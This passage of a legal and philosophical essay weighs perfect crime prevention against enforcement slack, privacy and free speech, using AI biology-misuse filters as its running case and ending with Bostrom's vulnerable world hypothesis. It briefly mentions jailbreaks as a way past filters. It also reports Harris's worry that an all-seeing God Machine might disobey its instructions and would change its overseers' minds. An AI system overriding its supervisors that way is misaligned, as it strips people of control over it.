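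Mercy may also work best when the public doesn't know about it. The law professor Meir Dan-Cohen, whose work Zittrain discusses, separates rules for how people should behave from rules for how judges should treat those who disobey. A legislature can threaten a heavy penalty so that people obey, while judges quietly spare someone who acted under duress. A machine that applies a published rule the same way every time can't make such unpublished exceptions.

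The claim that software cannot take account of context is weaker than it was. Hartzog and colleagues wrote in 2015 about programs that always give the same output for the same input. One of their examples was a robotic car that drives at 15 miles an hour on a freeway because a repair crew forgot to take down an electronic construction sign. In 2023, Custers imagined a self-learning system that could recognize a drive to the hospital. An AI model can now read a driver's explanation and weigh it against the facts.

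Günther, a law professor in Frankfurt, rejects the goal of perfect enforcement itself, so better software would not answer his objection. He considers both the perfect norm, which gives one right answer in every situation, and perfect compliance, in which nobody deviates, to be false ideals. He argues that if everyone received microdirectives, each person would know only their own, while the state would know them all. Citizens could no longer put themselves in one another's place, and solidarity among them would break down. In a democracy, citizens are also supposed to make the law that binds them, and to give and demand reasons for it. A system that collects data on their behavior and sends back instructions does not need their reasons. Günther fears that people who never have to judge a rule or decide to follow it will lose the ability to do so, a worry similar to Rich's about autonomy.

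He concedes that this is a question of degree, and that it would be hard to argue in public against a chip that stops a drunk driver from starting a car. The loss of moral capacity is also a prediction. People have long lived with locks and fences without any obvious decline in conscience, so the danger, if real, would come from automating a large share of everyday choices.

Police can use discretion to let people go, but also to target people unfairly or stop drivers on a pretext. The US Justice Department found that police in Ferguson, Missouri, enforced jaywalking rules disproportionately against Black residents, and Thomas lists Jacksonville, Minneapolis and Seattle as cities with a similar pattern. The law professor Elizabeth Joh has argued that widespread automated traffic enforcement could eliminate pretextual traffic stops, and Hartzog and colleagues accept that removing discretion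 has advantages in some areas.

Thomas notes that enforcing a rule against everyone is one cure for selective enforcement, but he doubts it would produce equality, because wealthy and senior people are harder to investigate and can afford to fight charges. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, stayed out of prison for nearly five years after her indictment, while some innocent people who cannot afford bail plead guilty. But these inequalities arise mostly in investigations and in court, so they are a poor argument against a red-light camera, which photographs drivers regardless of their wealth.

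Nobody wants an official to show mercy to someone about to release a pathogen, but context matters a great deal in identifying that person. The same question about a toxin may come from a poisoner or an emergency doctor. Human review can help the doctor if the filter blocks the question first and a reviewer releases it later, though this adds some delay and some risk that a good liar will deceive the reviewer. Countermeasures are harder to defend here. The equivalent of a mask is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the filter, and a company cannot leave jailbreaks open only to frustrated doctors. Hartzog and colleagues had lower-stakes enforcement in mind. They remark that the failures of red-light cameras and speed traps annoy innocent people but are not catastrophic.

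### Consent that depends on loose enforcement

In 2018 the Iowa Senate voted to ban traffic enforcement cameras, which supporters of the ban said violated the presumption of innocence. Citing the law professor Edward Cheng, Custers connects the ban with the idea that drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with a violation. On this view, the public has accepted speed limits only as police have always enforced them, with some violations going unpunished. The Netherlands, a country of about 17 million people, had 7.8 million traffic offenses in 2020. Few people campaign against speed limits, perhaps because they know that driving slightly too fast usually has no consequences. They might feel differently under a fully automated system, which Hartzog and colleagues estimate could issue a typical driver 500 tickets in an hour.

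The best evidence comes from Arlington, Texas, where activists collected more than 11,000 signatures to put red-light cameras on the ballot and 59 percent of voters supported banning them. The vote did not change the law against running red lights, so a majority apparently accepted the rule but not its full enforcement. The result does not show whether they wanted some chance of getting away with a violation or objected to errors, fines or surveillance.

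For a similar reason, American judges may once have left people room to break the law. Zittrain cites the law professor William Stuntz, who argued that courts in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries developed limits on searches partly to make unpopular laws, such as those against heresy and sedition, harder to enforce.

People who enforce a law can also give or withhold their consent to it. Zittrain compares two ways to ban smoking in public places: requiring the owner of each bar and restaurant to make customers comply, or installing smoke detectors that report every cigarette to a central office. Owners who think the ban is foolish can enforce it laxly, and lawmakers may notice, whereas lawmakers can't learn from the detectors what anyone thinks of the ban. He makes the same point about graver abuses, noting that police officers sometimes refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd.

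Hardly anyone's acceptance of the law against mass murder depends on the law sometimes failing. It is much less clear that the public has accepted the monitoring. A company can screen every conversation with a small staff, and users who object can't vote on the screening or count on a reluctant enforcer, such as a bar owner, to side with them.

### The case for full enforcement

Cheng does not argue for leaving room to break the law. Calo lists him with Joh and Neal Katyal among the legal scholars who want more regulation by architecture, meaning the design of places and devices, because they consider it less discriminatory or more effective. People's wish for a chance to avoid getting caught can even support this position. If drivers resent speeding tickets, a road that makes speeding uncomfortable may achieve more than another camera.

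Full enforcement might also get rid of bad laws. *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, an essay by the lawyer Steven Foster in Anchoring Truths, sets out this argument but rejects perfect enforcement, chiefly because a tyrant could take it over. If cameras fined every driver who went one mile an hour over the limit, the public would complain and its representatives would raise the limit. The same pressure would lead legislators to remove other laws that are outdated or too broad, and officials could then no longer pick a person they disliked and look for an offense.

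Arlington's voters instead got rid of the cameras and kept the law. Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol, is a harder case. By 1931 a federal commission had concluded that the government could not stop everyone from drinking, despite a historic enforcement effort, and repeal soon followed. A few years later a doctor learned that workers at a chemical plant had given up alcohol because drinking made them ill. They had been exposed to disulfiram, now sold as the anti-alcoholism drug Antabuse. Calo asks whether the government would have put disulfiram in the water supply if the discovery had come earlier, and thinks it probably would not have. If it had, drinkers might have demanded repeal even sooner, or politicians might have seen no illegal bars and no arrests, called the ban a success and kept it.

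Repeal seems most likely when a rule burdens many voters and they can see what is stopping them. Speed limits meet both conditions, but a sodomy law would not have burdened enough voters. A filter that wrongly blocks questions about viral proteins also affects few people, so it may not create political pressure, although a company that loses customers in biology has a commercial reason to fix it.

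### When the violation is mass killing

Thomas considers whether his argument for slack in enforcement applies to premeditated murder. He grants that cost seems irrelevant there, and that a worry about holding back public morality would be misplaced. He still objects to maximum enforcement of laws against even a short list of serious crimes, because the methods could oppress everyone. In Operation LASER, a program that used data from the surveillance company Palantir, Los Angeles police contacted their targets more than 30 times a week, directly or through friends and family. Thomas doubts that this would be acceptable even if its only purpose were to prevent grave crimes. A filter that withholds an answer does much less to a person than this kind of policing, though repeated account reviews and police referrals come closer.

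Zittrain offers a test that separates the cases better. He would avoid prevention by design when the police can already discover the harm and later remedies deal with it well. No later remedy can deal with a pandemic, so this part of the test favors prevention. But he is also more suspicious of prevention that stops speech than of prevention that stops physical harm. A misuse filter acts on questions and answers, which are speech, and most of the speech it examines is lawful.

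Zittrain's worry about governments also still applies to preventing catastrophic AI misuse. Tools for cheap surveillance spread easily between countries, and he thinks the harm they do under repressive governments might outweigh the benefit of better enforcement in free countries. Software that detects discussion of pathogens could differ from software that detects plans for a protest mainly in its training examples.

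No one in this debate defends leaving room to break the law for someone who is trying to kill thousands. Lawful users, such as biologists, don't strictly need that room either, because their questions are usually legal. They need a filter that blocks fewer harmless questions and a person who will reconsider refusals. Both changes can also make things somewhat easier for attackers, because the company cannot reliably tell them from biologists. For the same reason, a filter tight enough to stop the last attacker would turn away many more biologists.

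## Freedom, privacy and constitutional limits on prevention

A filter that never blocked a legitimate biologist would still face objections, because it would take away a choice that people otherwise make for themselves and would have to scan what they write. Rich lists arguments for and against making a crime impossible, some of which would apply even to a system that made no mistakes.

### Rich's list of benefits and costs

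The main benefit is that nobody suffers the crime. Society also saves the cost of investigations, trials and prisons. When Rich wrote, a year in an American prison cost just under $24,000. The would-be offender avoids a criminal record, and his children do not lose a parent to prison. The police no longer need to stop people on suspicion of that crime, so they stop fewer innocent people, and an officer's prejudices matter less. Over time, people may come to think of the act as something one simply doesn't do.

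Many of the burdens fall on people who never meant to break the law. A device may block lawful acts, or require people to do something extra, such as blow into a tube before starting the car. It may also collect sensitive information. To tell crimes from lawful behavior that comes close to crime, it has to examine both, and that lawful behavior is often what people most want to keep private. A filter that blocks child abuse images, for example, could reveal who looks at legal pornography. Once the device is in place, others will want to add functions to it. A speed limiter doesn't need to record where the car goes, but insurers and the police would find that record useful.

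Prevention also has drawbacks for society. The people who defeat the device are likely to be the most determined offenders, and the police may have stopped looking for them because they think the problem is solved. Others may switch to a different method or a different crime. Without trials, the public has fewer occasions to hear why the act is wrong, or to argue that it isn't.

Rich does not add these up, because the result depends on the crime and the device. But for drunk driving, he would rather wrongly stop a few sober drivers than let a few drunk ones through. This reverses the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The reversal makes sense because a sober driver whose car won't start loses much less than an innocent person in prison. So does a biologist whose request an AI model refuses, although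 American law protects speech more than driving.

### Crimes that depend on a state of mind

Rich finds no legal right to commit a crime. Courts have rejected such a right, so someone who sued because a device stopped them from breaking the law would almost certainly lose. Rich still opposes perfect prevention for most crimes, and he explained why in a 2012 newspaper column, which Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* quotes at length.

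The column distinguishes crimes that require a guilty mind, such as intent or recklessness, from strict-liability offenses, for which the offender's state of mind doesn't matter. Drunk driving and selling tainted drugs are strict-liability offenses. A device that stops them merely enforces the statute, and Rich considers this permissible and possibly good policy. Murder, robbery and arson require a guilty mind, and he thinks perfect prevention of these crimes threatens people's right to be free in their thoughts, "even when those thoughts turn to crime".

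Whether prevention threatens freedom of thought depends on how it works. Rich considers, for example, drugs that could suppress thoughts associated with crime. A device that stopped arson but allowed campfires would need to know what the person holding the match intended. A match that wouldn't light for anyone would leave people's thoughts alone, but it would also stop campfires. To prevent a crime that differs from an innocent act only in intent, a government must therefore either look into people's minds or block innocent acts.

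Biological weapons present the same choice. The main US offense is to make or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, and the statute exempts research and other peaceful purposes, so two laboratories could hold the same virus and only one be breaking the law. Filtering requests by users' intentions would come close to what Rich fears. Withholding certain instructions from everyone would not police thoughts, but it would obstruct vaccine research. Taken literally, Rich's column would permit perfect prevention of drunk driving but not of mass murder, which is hard to accept when the method is only to withhold instructions.

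It is also unclear how far American law protects thought. In *Two Views of First Amendment Thought Privacy*, the law professor Adam Kolber explains that, on one reading, the First Amendment's free speech guarantee protects thoughts only when they are bound up with expression. A question typed into a chatbot is already expression, but on this reading a drug that removed the wish to ask it might not violate the amendment.

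### Whether the freedom to do wrong has value

In a separate column, *When preventing crime stunts moral growth*, Rich argues that people become moral adults partly by making wrong choices. He is especially troubled by prevention that people don't notice, and he would require any preventive device to show what it is doing. By that standard, an AI model should refuse a dangerous question openly rather than quietly give a useless answer.

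Philosophers have debated the value of this freedom using a much more extreme device. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend a thought experiment they first published in 2012. The God Machine is a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes that person change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores petty theft and tax evasion, because Persson and Savulescu regard any interference with freedom as bad in itself and justified only if it prevents something worse. They use the machine to examine whether people have a good reason for disliking it, and do not expect anyone to build it.

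In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris (2010) starts from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made human beings able to stand but "free to fall". Harris argues that without the freedom to fall, nobody can choose to be good, and that there is no virtue in doing what one must.

Persson and Savulescu answer with an argument that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made in 1969. Suppose a mechanism in your brain would step in if you were about to decide to do something wrong. You think it over and decide to do the right thing, so the mechanism never operates. You seem to deserve as much credit as someone without the mechanism, because you acted for the same reasons. Similarly, a person who is happy to stay in a room stays there freely, even if the door is locked and he doesn't know it. If this is right, the God Machine would leave most people's virtue intact, since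 most people never come close to deciding to commit murder.

In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) replies with cases in which someone loses a freedom without finding out. In one, the authorities secretly cancel the passport of a man who never happens to travel. In another, a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case her life becomes unbearable, and the God Machine replaces them with sugar pills that she never takes. Both people seem to have lost something. But a passport is worth having, and Harris thinks a way to end one's own suffering is too. These examples do not settle whether the ability to commit murder is also worth having, which is the point in dispute.

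Harris's reasons for valuing the freedom to fall are also unclear, and *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* finds his explanations inconsistent. The paper also distinguishes devices that change people's motives from those that only limit what they can do. A misuse filter is the second kind. A would-be poisoner who gets a refusal has still made a choice, and may reconsider or look elsewhere. The filter therefore lacks the God Machine's most disturbing feature, its power to change the decision itself.

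Harris is more persuasive when he asks whether anyone could trust the machine. A computer able to recognize every grave wrong would have to think for itself, and it might not follow its instructions. He imagines it concluding that the pleasures of sight lead people into temptation, and arranging for all future children to be born blind. He had also asked who would regulate it, and Persson and Savulescu suggest regular review by an elected assembly. But killing and torturing innocent people would stay on the machine's blacklist permanently, and if the members were about to vote to take either off it, the machine would change their minds. This limits democracy, as they admit, and it also gives the machine power over the people who are supposed to supervise it.

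The English legal scholar Roger Brownsword is more concerned about what happens when a society relies on many such devices. In *Rights, Regulation and the Technological Revolution* (2008), he describes a moral community as one whose members try to do the right thing for the right reason. A law leaves people to decide whether to obey, even when the penalty is prison. If technology makes disobedience impossible, they no longer need a reason to obey. Günther's objection to perfect compliance is similar. But in *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), Brownsword says that a government's first responsibility is to protect the conditions on which human life and every community depend, and he accepts that technical prevention may be justified for that purpose. A deliberate pandemic, unlike shoplifting, would threaten those conditions.

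### Freedom and unchecked power

The republican tradition in political philosophy offers a different reason to object to a mechanism that never operates. Its best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person loses liberty whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. Pettit considers the slave unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked, so the slave has to hope that he stays kind.

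This explains what is wrong in the passport case better than Harris does. The man's ability to travel depends on the goodwill of officials who can cancel his passport without telling him. The same reasoning applies to a system that reads everyone's questions. Even if it blocks only weapons instructions today, its users are less free if its operator can start blocking information about protests or abortion tomorrow and nobody can prevent that.

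Pettit argues that a law can restrict citizens without dominating them, and so without making them unfree, if they share control over it and can contest how officials apply it. His view therefore supports checks on a filter, such as published rules, independent appeals and a way to change the rules, and does not require abolishing it. It is hard to decide how much checking is enough, because every effective police force could abuse its power to some extent, and a standard that no government could meet would be useless for choosing between governments.

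### The American rule on searches that reveal only crime

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Since the 1960s, courts have mostly asked whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In three cases, the Supreme Court held that some methods of finding contraband do not count as searches.

In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents had a trained dog sniff an air traveler's luggage. The Court said that the sniff was not a search, because it revealed only whether the bags contained narcotics and did not require opening them. It still ruled against the agents because they had held the bags for 90 minutes. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged package and found white powder, which a federal agent then tested. The Court held that a test showing only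 whether a powder is cocaine does not invade any legitimate privacy. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the police stopped a man for driving 6 miles per hour over the speed limit. While one officer wrote him a warning, another walked a dog around the car, and the dog alerted to marijuana in the trunk. The Court upheld the search that followed.

The reasoning is that nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding something illegal to possess, and that the test reveals nothing about people who have no contraband. In his dissent in *Jacobsen*, Justice William Brennan imagined a device that could detect cocaine from a distance. Under this reasoning, the police could drive through a neighborhood and identify every home that contained the drug without violating the Constitution. *What is Fourth Amendment contraband?*, a law journal article, describes current versions of the idea. An officer with a laptop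 and an antenna can check each house on a street for the signal of a stolen phone. A program can search a hard drive for child abuse images without a person looking at any of the files.

*Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* (Fallon, 2024) argues that the Fourth Amendment permits perfect enforcement. The amendment does not protect against a technology that identifies illegal conduct and reveals nothing innocent, so a government with enough such technology could punish every offense without violating it. Like Custers, Fallon thinks that morals and laws need some lawbreaking to develop. Procedural rules, such as a warrant requirement, cannot guarantee that any lawbreaking remains possible, since the police could follow them all and still catch everyone. He therefore proposes "substantive criminal procedure", which would protect some illegal conduct itself. Courts would then have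 to decide which crimes deserve protection, a choice that Americans usually leave to legislatures, but the courts could exclude biological weapons without much difficulty.

In *Binary Searches and the Central Meaning of the Fourth Amendment*, the law professor Lawrence Rosenthal defends the existing approach. (He is not the Danny Rosenthal who disagrees with Rich about impossibility structures.) He thinks that because a binary search gives only a yes or a no, it is unlikely to harm any legitimate interest of innocent people, and courts could allow it even when the police have no particular suspect. He also asks what right an owner has to hide an object that the government may ban even in a private home. Another law professor, Kenneth Melilli, argues from the text of the amendment that a dog's sniff is not a search.

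The Supreme Court set one limit in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), where a bare majority held that the police conduct a search when they bring a drug dog to the front door of a house. Fallon's statement that there is no protection is therefore slightly too strong. But Rosenthal points out that the police can avoid this limit by using a device that works without anyone stepping onto the property.

Much of this argument assumes that the test is accurate. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, called the infallible dog a legal fiction and cited tests in which dogs gave false alerts 12.5 to 60 percent of the time. A false alert leads the police to search the car of someone who has done nothing wrong, so innocent people do have an interest at stake.

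The law professor Jane Bambauer (2024), in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, would still object to a perfectly accurate test, on grounds of tyranny rather than privacy. She defines a filtered dragnet as a digital search that starts from the details of a crime, automatically examines a large amount of data, and shows the police only relevant information about people who very probably committed it. Such a search can protect privacy better than ordinary detective work because it clears people the police would otherwise have investigated. In her view, American law criminalizes too much, punishes too harshly and lets officials choose whom to pursue, and people have put up with this because the police rarely detect most offenses. If detection became nearly perfect, almost everyone would depend on an official's mercy, much as Pettit's slave depends on a kind master.

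Bambauer proposes that courts accept filtered dragnets if the police use them evenhandedly, but allow arrest and imprisonment only for conduct that people generally recognize as heinous. She admits that this bargain is very ambitious. She wants both changes at once because better detection under present laws would expose far too many people to prison. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* similarly supports judges who consider the content of the criminal law when they review investigative methods. Bambauer's proposal would limit the police least where the harm is greatest, since an attempt to start a pandemic would easily meet her standard for arrest.

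### Prior restraint and overbreadth

A filter that reports nobody to the police can still block lawful speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of governments that stop speech before it occurs. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed judges to shut down scandalous newspapers. The Court said governments could still block publication in a few exceptional cases, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

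The closest precedent for weapons information is a 1979 case about *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article because wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. Months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case. So at least one judge has accepted prior restraint to prevent a catastrophe, but no appeals court ruled on his decision. The order also became pointless once the information was available elsewhere, and a filter could become pointless for the same reason.

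The other main problem is overbreadth. US courts can strike down a law that restricts a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech it may lawfully ban. They usually tolerate a small excess, because a judge can correct it when the government prosecutes someone whose speech was lawful. Rich observes that a mandatory filter removes this chance because it blocks the message, so there is no prosecution. He therefore calls mandatory filters that catch lawful speech "true prior restraints". The people they block may also have a claim to notice and a hearing, which automated systems handle badly.

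Rich's example is an imaginary law requiring a filter on all internet traffic to stop child abuse images. Pennsylvania had already tried something similar with a 2002 law that required internet providers to block sites containing such images when the state told them to. In trying to block fewer than 400 sites, the providers also blocked more than a million unrelated ones that shared the same numerical addresses. A federal court struck down the law in 2004, although nobody disputed that the images were illegal.

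### The European ruling on upload filters

The European Union's highest court has ruled directly on mandatory filters. Under Article 17 of a 2019 copyright directive, sites such as YouTube are liable for their users' infringing uploads unless they make best efforts to block works that the owners have identified. Poland asked the court to annul the core of this rule, arguing that sites could comply only by scanning every upload before it appeared, which would violate freedom of expression.

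In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (case C-401/19), decided in April 2022, the court agreed with much of Poland's argument but rejected its challenge. It accepted that large sites have to use automatic filters and that this restricts expression, but found the restriction lawful because the directive included safeguards. A filter that might block lawful uploads because it cannot adequately distinguish them from unlawful ones would violate the right to freedom of expression. Users must remain free to upload quotations, criticism and parody. Copyright owners have to supply the information that identifies their works, and users must have a way to complain that includes review by a person.

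The court also held that the law cannot require a site to block material if the site would have to assess independently whether the material is unlawful. A filter can match an upload to a film, but it is much worse at deciding whether a clip is a parody. The ruling therefore allows mandatory filters mainly for clear cases and leaves doubtful ones to be decided after upload. This approach works for copyright because a film company can recover most of its loss afterwards.

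### One biology filter, chosen or required

Suppose a misuse filter blocks detailed help with making certain pathogens deadlier or more contagious. A company might run the filter by choice and decide what to block, or a statute might require every provider to run the same filter, with a government agency deciding what to block. A biologist who gets a refusal loses the same thing in both cases, so Harris's dispute with Persson and Savulescu applies equally to both. The law, however, treats a company's voluntary filter differently from one the government requires.

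The biologist probably has no constitutional claim, because the First Amendment leaves the company, as a private business, free to refuse. The company may even be able to invoke the amendment to defend its filter. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as the platform's own expression.

She would have a much better case against the statute. The government could argue that weapons instructions are part of a crime and deserve no protection. But a 1999 federal law against teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction applies only if the teacher intends the information for a violent crime or knows that the recipient does. A filter that blocks the same instructions for everyone goes further. The government would probably have to show that it had no less restrictive way to prevent the harm. A short list, quick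 appeals and exceptions for vetted researchers would all help it show this.

It is unclear whether the First Amendment covers a model's answers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined to hold, at that stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech. The biologist could still rely on her right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has recognized since 1965.

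The Fourth Amendment also leaves the company free to scan its own service. *Jacobsen* began with a search by a private company, and the Court allowed the agent to look again at what the employees had already found. A legal duty to scan could change this. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railroads because the government had strongly encouraged the tests. US law requires online companies to report the child abuse images they find but not to look for them, and courts have relied on that difference in treating the companies' scanning as private.

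If the statutory filter reported people to the police, the rule about searches that reveal only crime would be a poor defense, because a question about a virus is not contraband. Suppose one biology question in a million comes from a would-be attacker, and the filter wrongly flags one harmless question in a thousand. The filter would report about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker. It also would not meet Bambauer's definition of a filtered dragnet, since she requires a high probability of guilt before the police see anything. A filter that only blocked questions and told nobody would avoid most of this problem.

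In Europe, under the upload-filter ruling, courts would most readily allow a mandatory filter if the agency specified what to block, much as copyright owners identify their works. A particular genetic sequence or laboratory protocol might qualify. A duty to block anything that "could assist" a weapons program would require the company to make the kind of independent judgment that the court ruled out for copyright. The court might allow a broader duty to counter a threat to millions of lives, but it did not say so in the ruling.

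On Pettit's view, the two versions rank in the opposite order. The statute is easier to attack in court, but citizens can vote out the legislators who passed it and challenge the agency that applies it. Users have no such control over the company, which can change its list overnight, and moving to a competitor helps little if all the leading companies block the same things. The statute has this advantage only if the public can examine the agency's list, but a detailed list would also show attackers which information is worth finding.

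Officials can also press a company to adopt a filter without passing a law. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices about objectionable titles, and police followed up with visits. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship, though no law banned the books. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. But officials may still try to persuade companies, and users can seldom prove coercion. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people claimed that federal pressure had led social media companies to remove their posts. They lost because they could not link particular officials to particular removals.

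## The vulnerable-world argument for near-perfect prevention

Every legal limit on prevention lets some crimes succeed, and people accept this because a society can survive burglaries and even murders. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers technologies so destructive that society could not survive even a few successful crimes. It argues that protection against them might require governments to stop nearly every attempt, using far more surveillance than any country has now.

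### Drawing inventions from an urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which he attributes to luck.

His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. If a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. He could hardly have persuaded them to keep quiet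 without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, students would have wondered what it was hiding, and some would have worked it out. The authorities might not have had the political will to confiscate glass and batteries until a few cities had been destroyed.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose the act. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost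 to themselves. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world economic output of more than half for over a decade.

He describes four ways in which a technology could do this.

| Type | Imagined example | Who causes the damage | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Individuals or small groups | Stopping nearly every attempt |
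| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states | Agreements that states cannot break |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Millions of people who each do a little harm | Rules that most people follow in most countries |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Scientists who believe it is safe | More caution before the experiment |

Near-perfect policing of individuals matters mainly for weapons that are easy to make. In the warming example, Bostrom accepts imperfect enforcement because emissions build up slowly and the authorities can penalize polluters afterwards. In the first-strike example, tighter control over citizens would not remove a state's reasons to attack, and might make wars between states worse.

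A weapon could destroy civilization even if few people were able to make it. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. AI companies are most concerned about the biological scenario.

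### Why stopping most attackers may not be enough

A government could respond to an easily made weapon without watching everyone, but each alternative has limits. Threatening severe punishment would not deter someone who is prepared to die, as in Shavell's model. Restricting the materials would not work if they were already everywhere. Bostrom considers suppressing the instructions a stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover them. A misuse filter suppresses instructions, so by his reasoning it can protect a civilization only temporarily.

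A government could also try to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass death. Bostrom thinks halving this number might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attacks it would take to devastate civilization. It could take one or a great many, depending on the technology.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people would each carry out one attack. The number of attacks needed for devastation is unknown, but it is equally likely to fall in each of six ranges: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on up to 1 million. The 1,000 attacks would be enough in the three lowest ranges, so the chance of devastation is 50 percent.

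| Attackers stopped | Attackers left | Chance of devastation | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 500 | 45% | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 33% | 33% |
| 99% | 10 | 17% | 67% |

Most economists would not expect a police force to catch as many as 90 percent of speeders. But in this example, a system that stopped 90 percent of attackers would still leave two-thirds of the risk. Stopping the next 90 attackers would reduce the risk by as much as stopping the first 900.

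The result depends on how the uncertainty about the number of attacks needed for devastation is distributed. If devastation were known to take at least 500 attacks, stopping 90 percent of the attackers would eliminate the risk. The case for near-perfect prevention is therefore strongest for a weapon that spreads by itself, such as a contagious germ, because one release might be enough.

### The High-tech Panopticon

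Bostrom concludes that protecting against easy weapons in general would require extremely effective preventive policing, meaning the capacity to detect and stop dangerous acts before anyone completes them. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what this might involve.

Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places where other sensors cover them. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and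 names until an investigation needs them. Both software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

Bostrom estimates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world economic output. He says the system would plausibly save money even if it never prevented a cataclysm, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. But this saving would come from using the system to enforce ordinary law, which is what defenders of enforcement slack fear.

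He also discusses preventively jailing people when unreliable evidence suggests a greater than 1 percent chance that they will try to destroy a city. He predicts that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would reverse Blackstone's maxim.

A government would need time to build such a system, and it might have very little warning. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger could explain how anyone might use it to kill millions. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

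He also concedes that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views, and that people might become guarded and conventional if they knew everything was on record. Some threats would also call for strong global governance, because one country without safeguards could endanger all the others. If a harmful ideology took over a world government, political progress might end permanently, since nobody could try an alternative elsewhere.

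### What Bostrom actually claims

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. In his view, the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He declines to say whether the Panopticon's surveillance would be desirable overall, although critics often treat it as a policy he wants governments to adopt now. His argument covers only acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns.

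Some of his statements seem to support the stronger reading, but they are limited in scope. He states at the start of the paper that a general capacity to deal with easy weapons of mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", but this concerns protection against every such invention, including those nobody has foreseen. He also calls it unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery for controlling its citizens, but only if a single malicious act could cause a pandemic that killed billions, and he allows for other methods that are just as reliable.

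For dangers people can already identify, Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff at some laboratories, stricter customer checks by biotech suppliers, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. A filter on biology questions is much more like these measures than like the freedom tag. A person can support the filter and still reject the vulnerable world hypothesis, because the filter is justified if its protection against one kind of weapon outweighs its drawbacks.

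The argument for near-perfect policing depends on four premises: a weapon is both easy to make and enormously destructive, many people can get the means to make it, some of them want to use it, and no adequate defense will be available in time. Research published in 2026 mostly concerns how easy such weapons are becoming to make and how widely the means will spread.

### Recent evidence on whether AI makes mass harm easier

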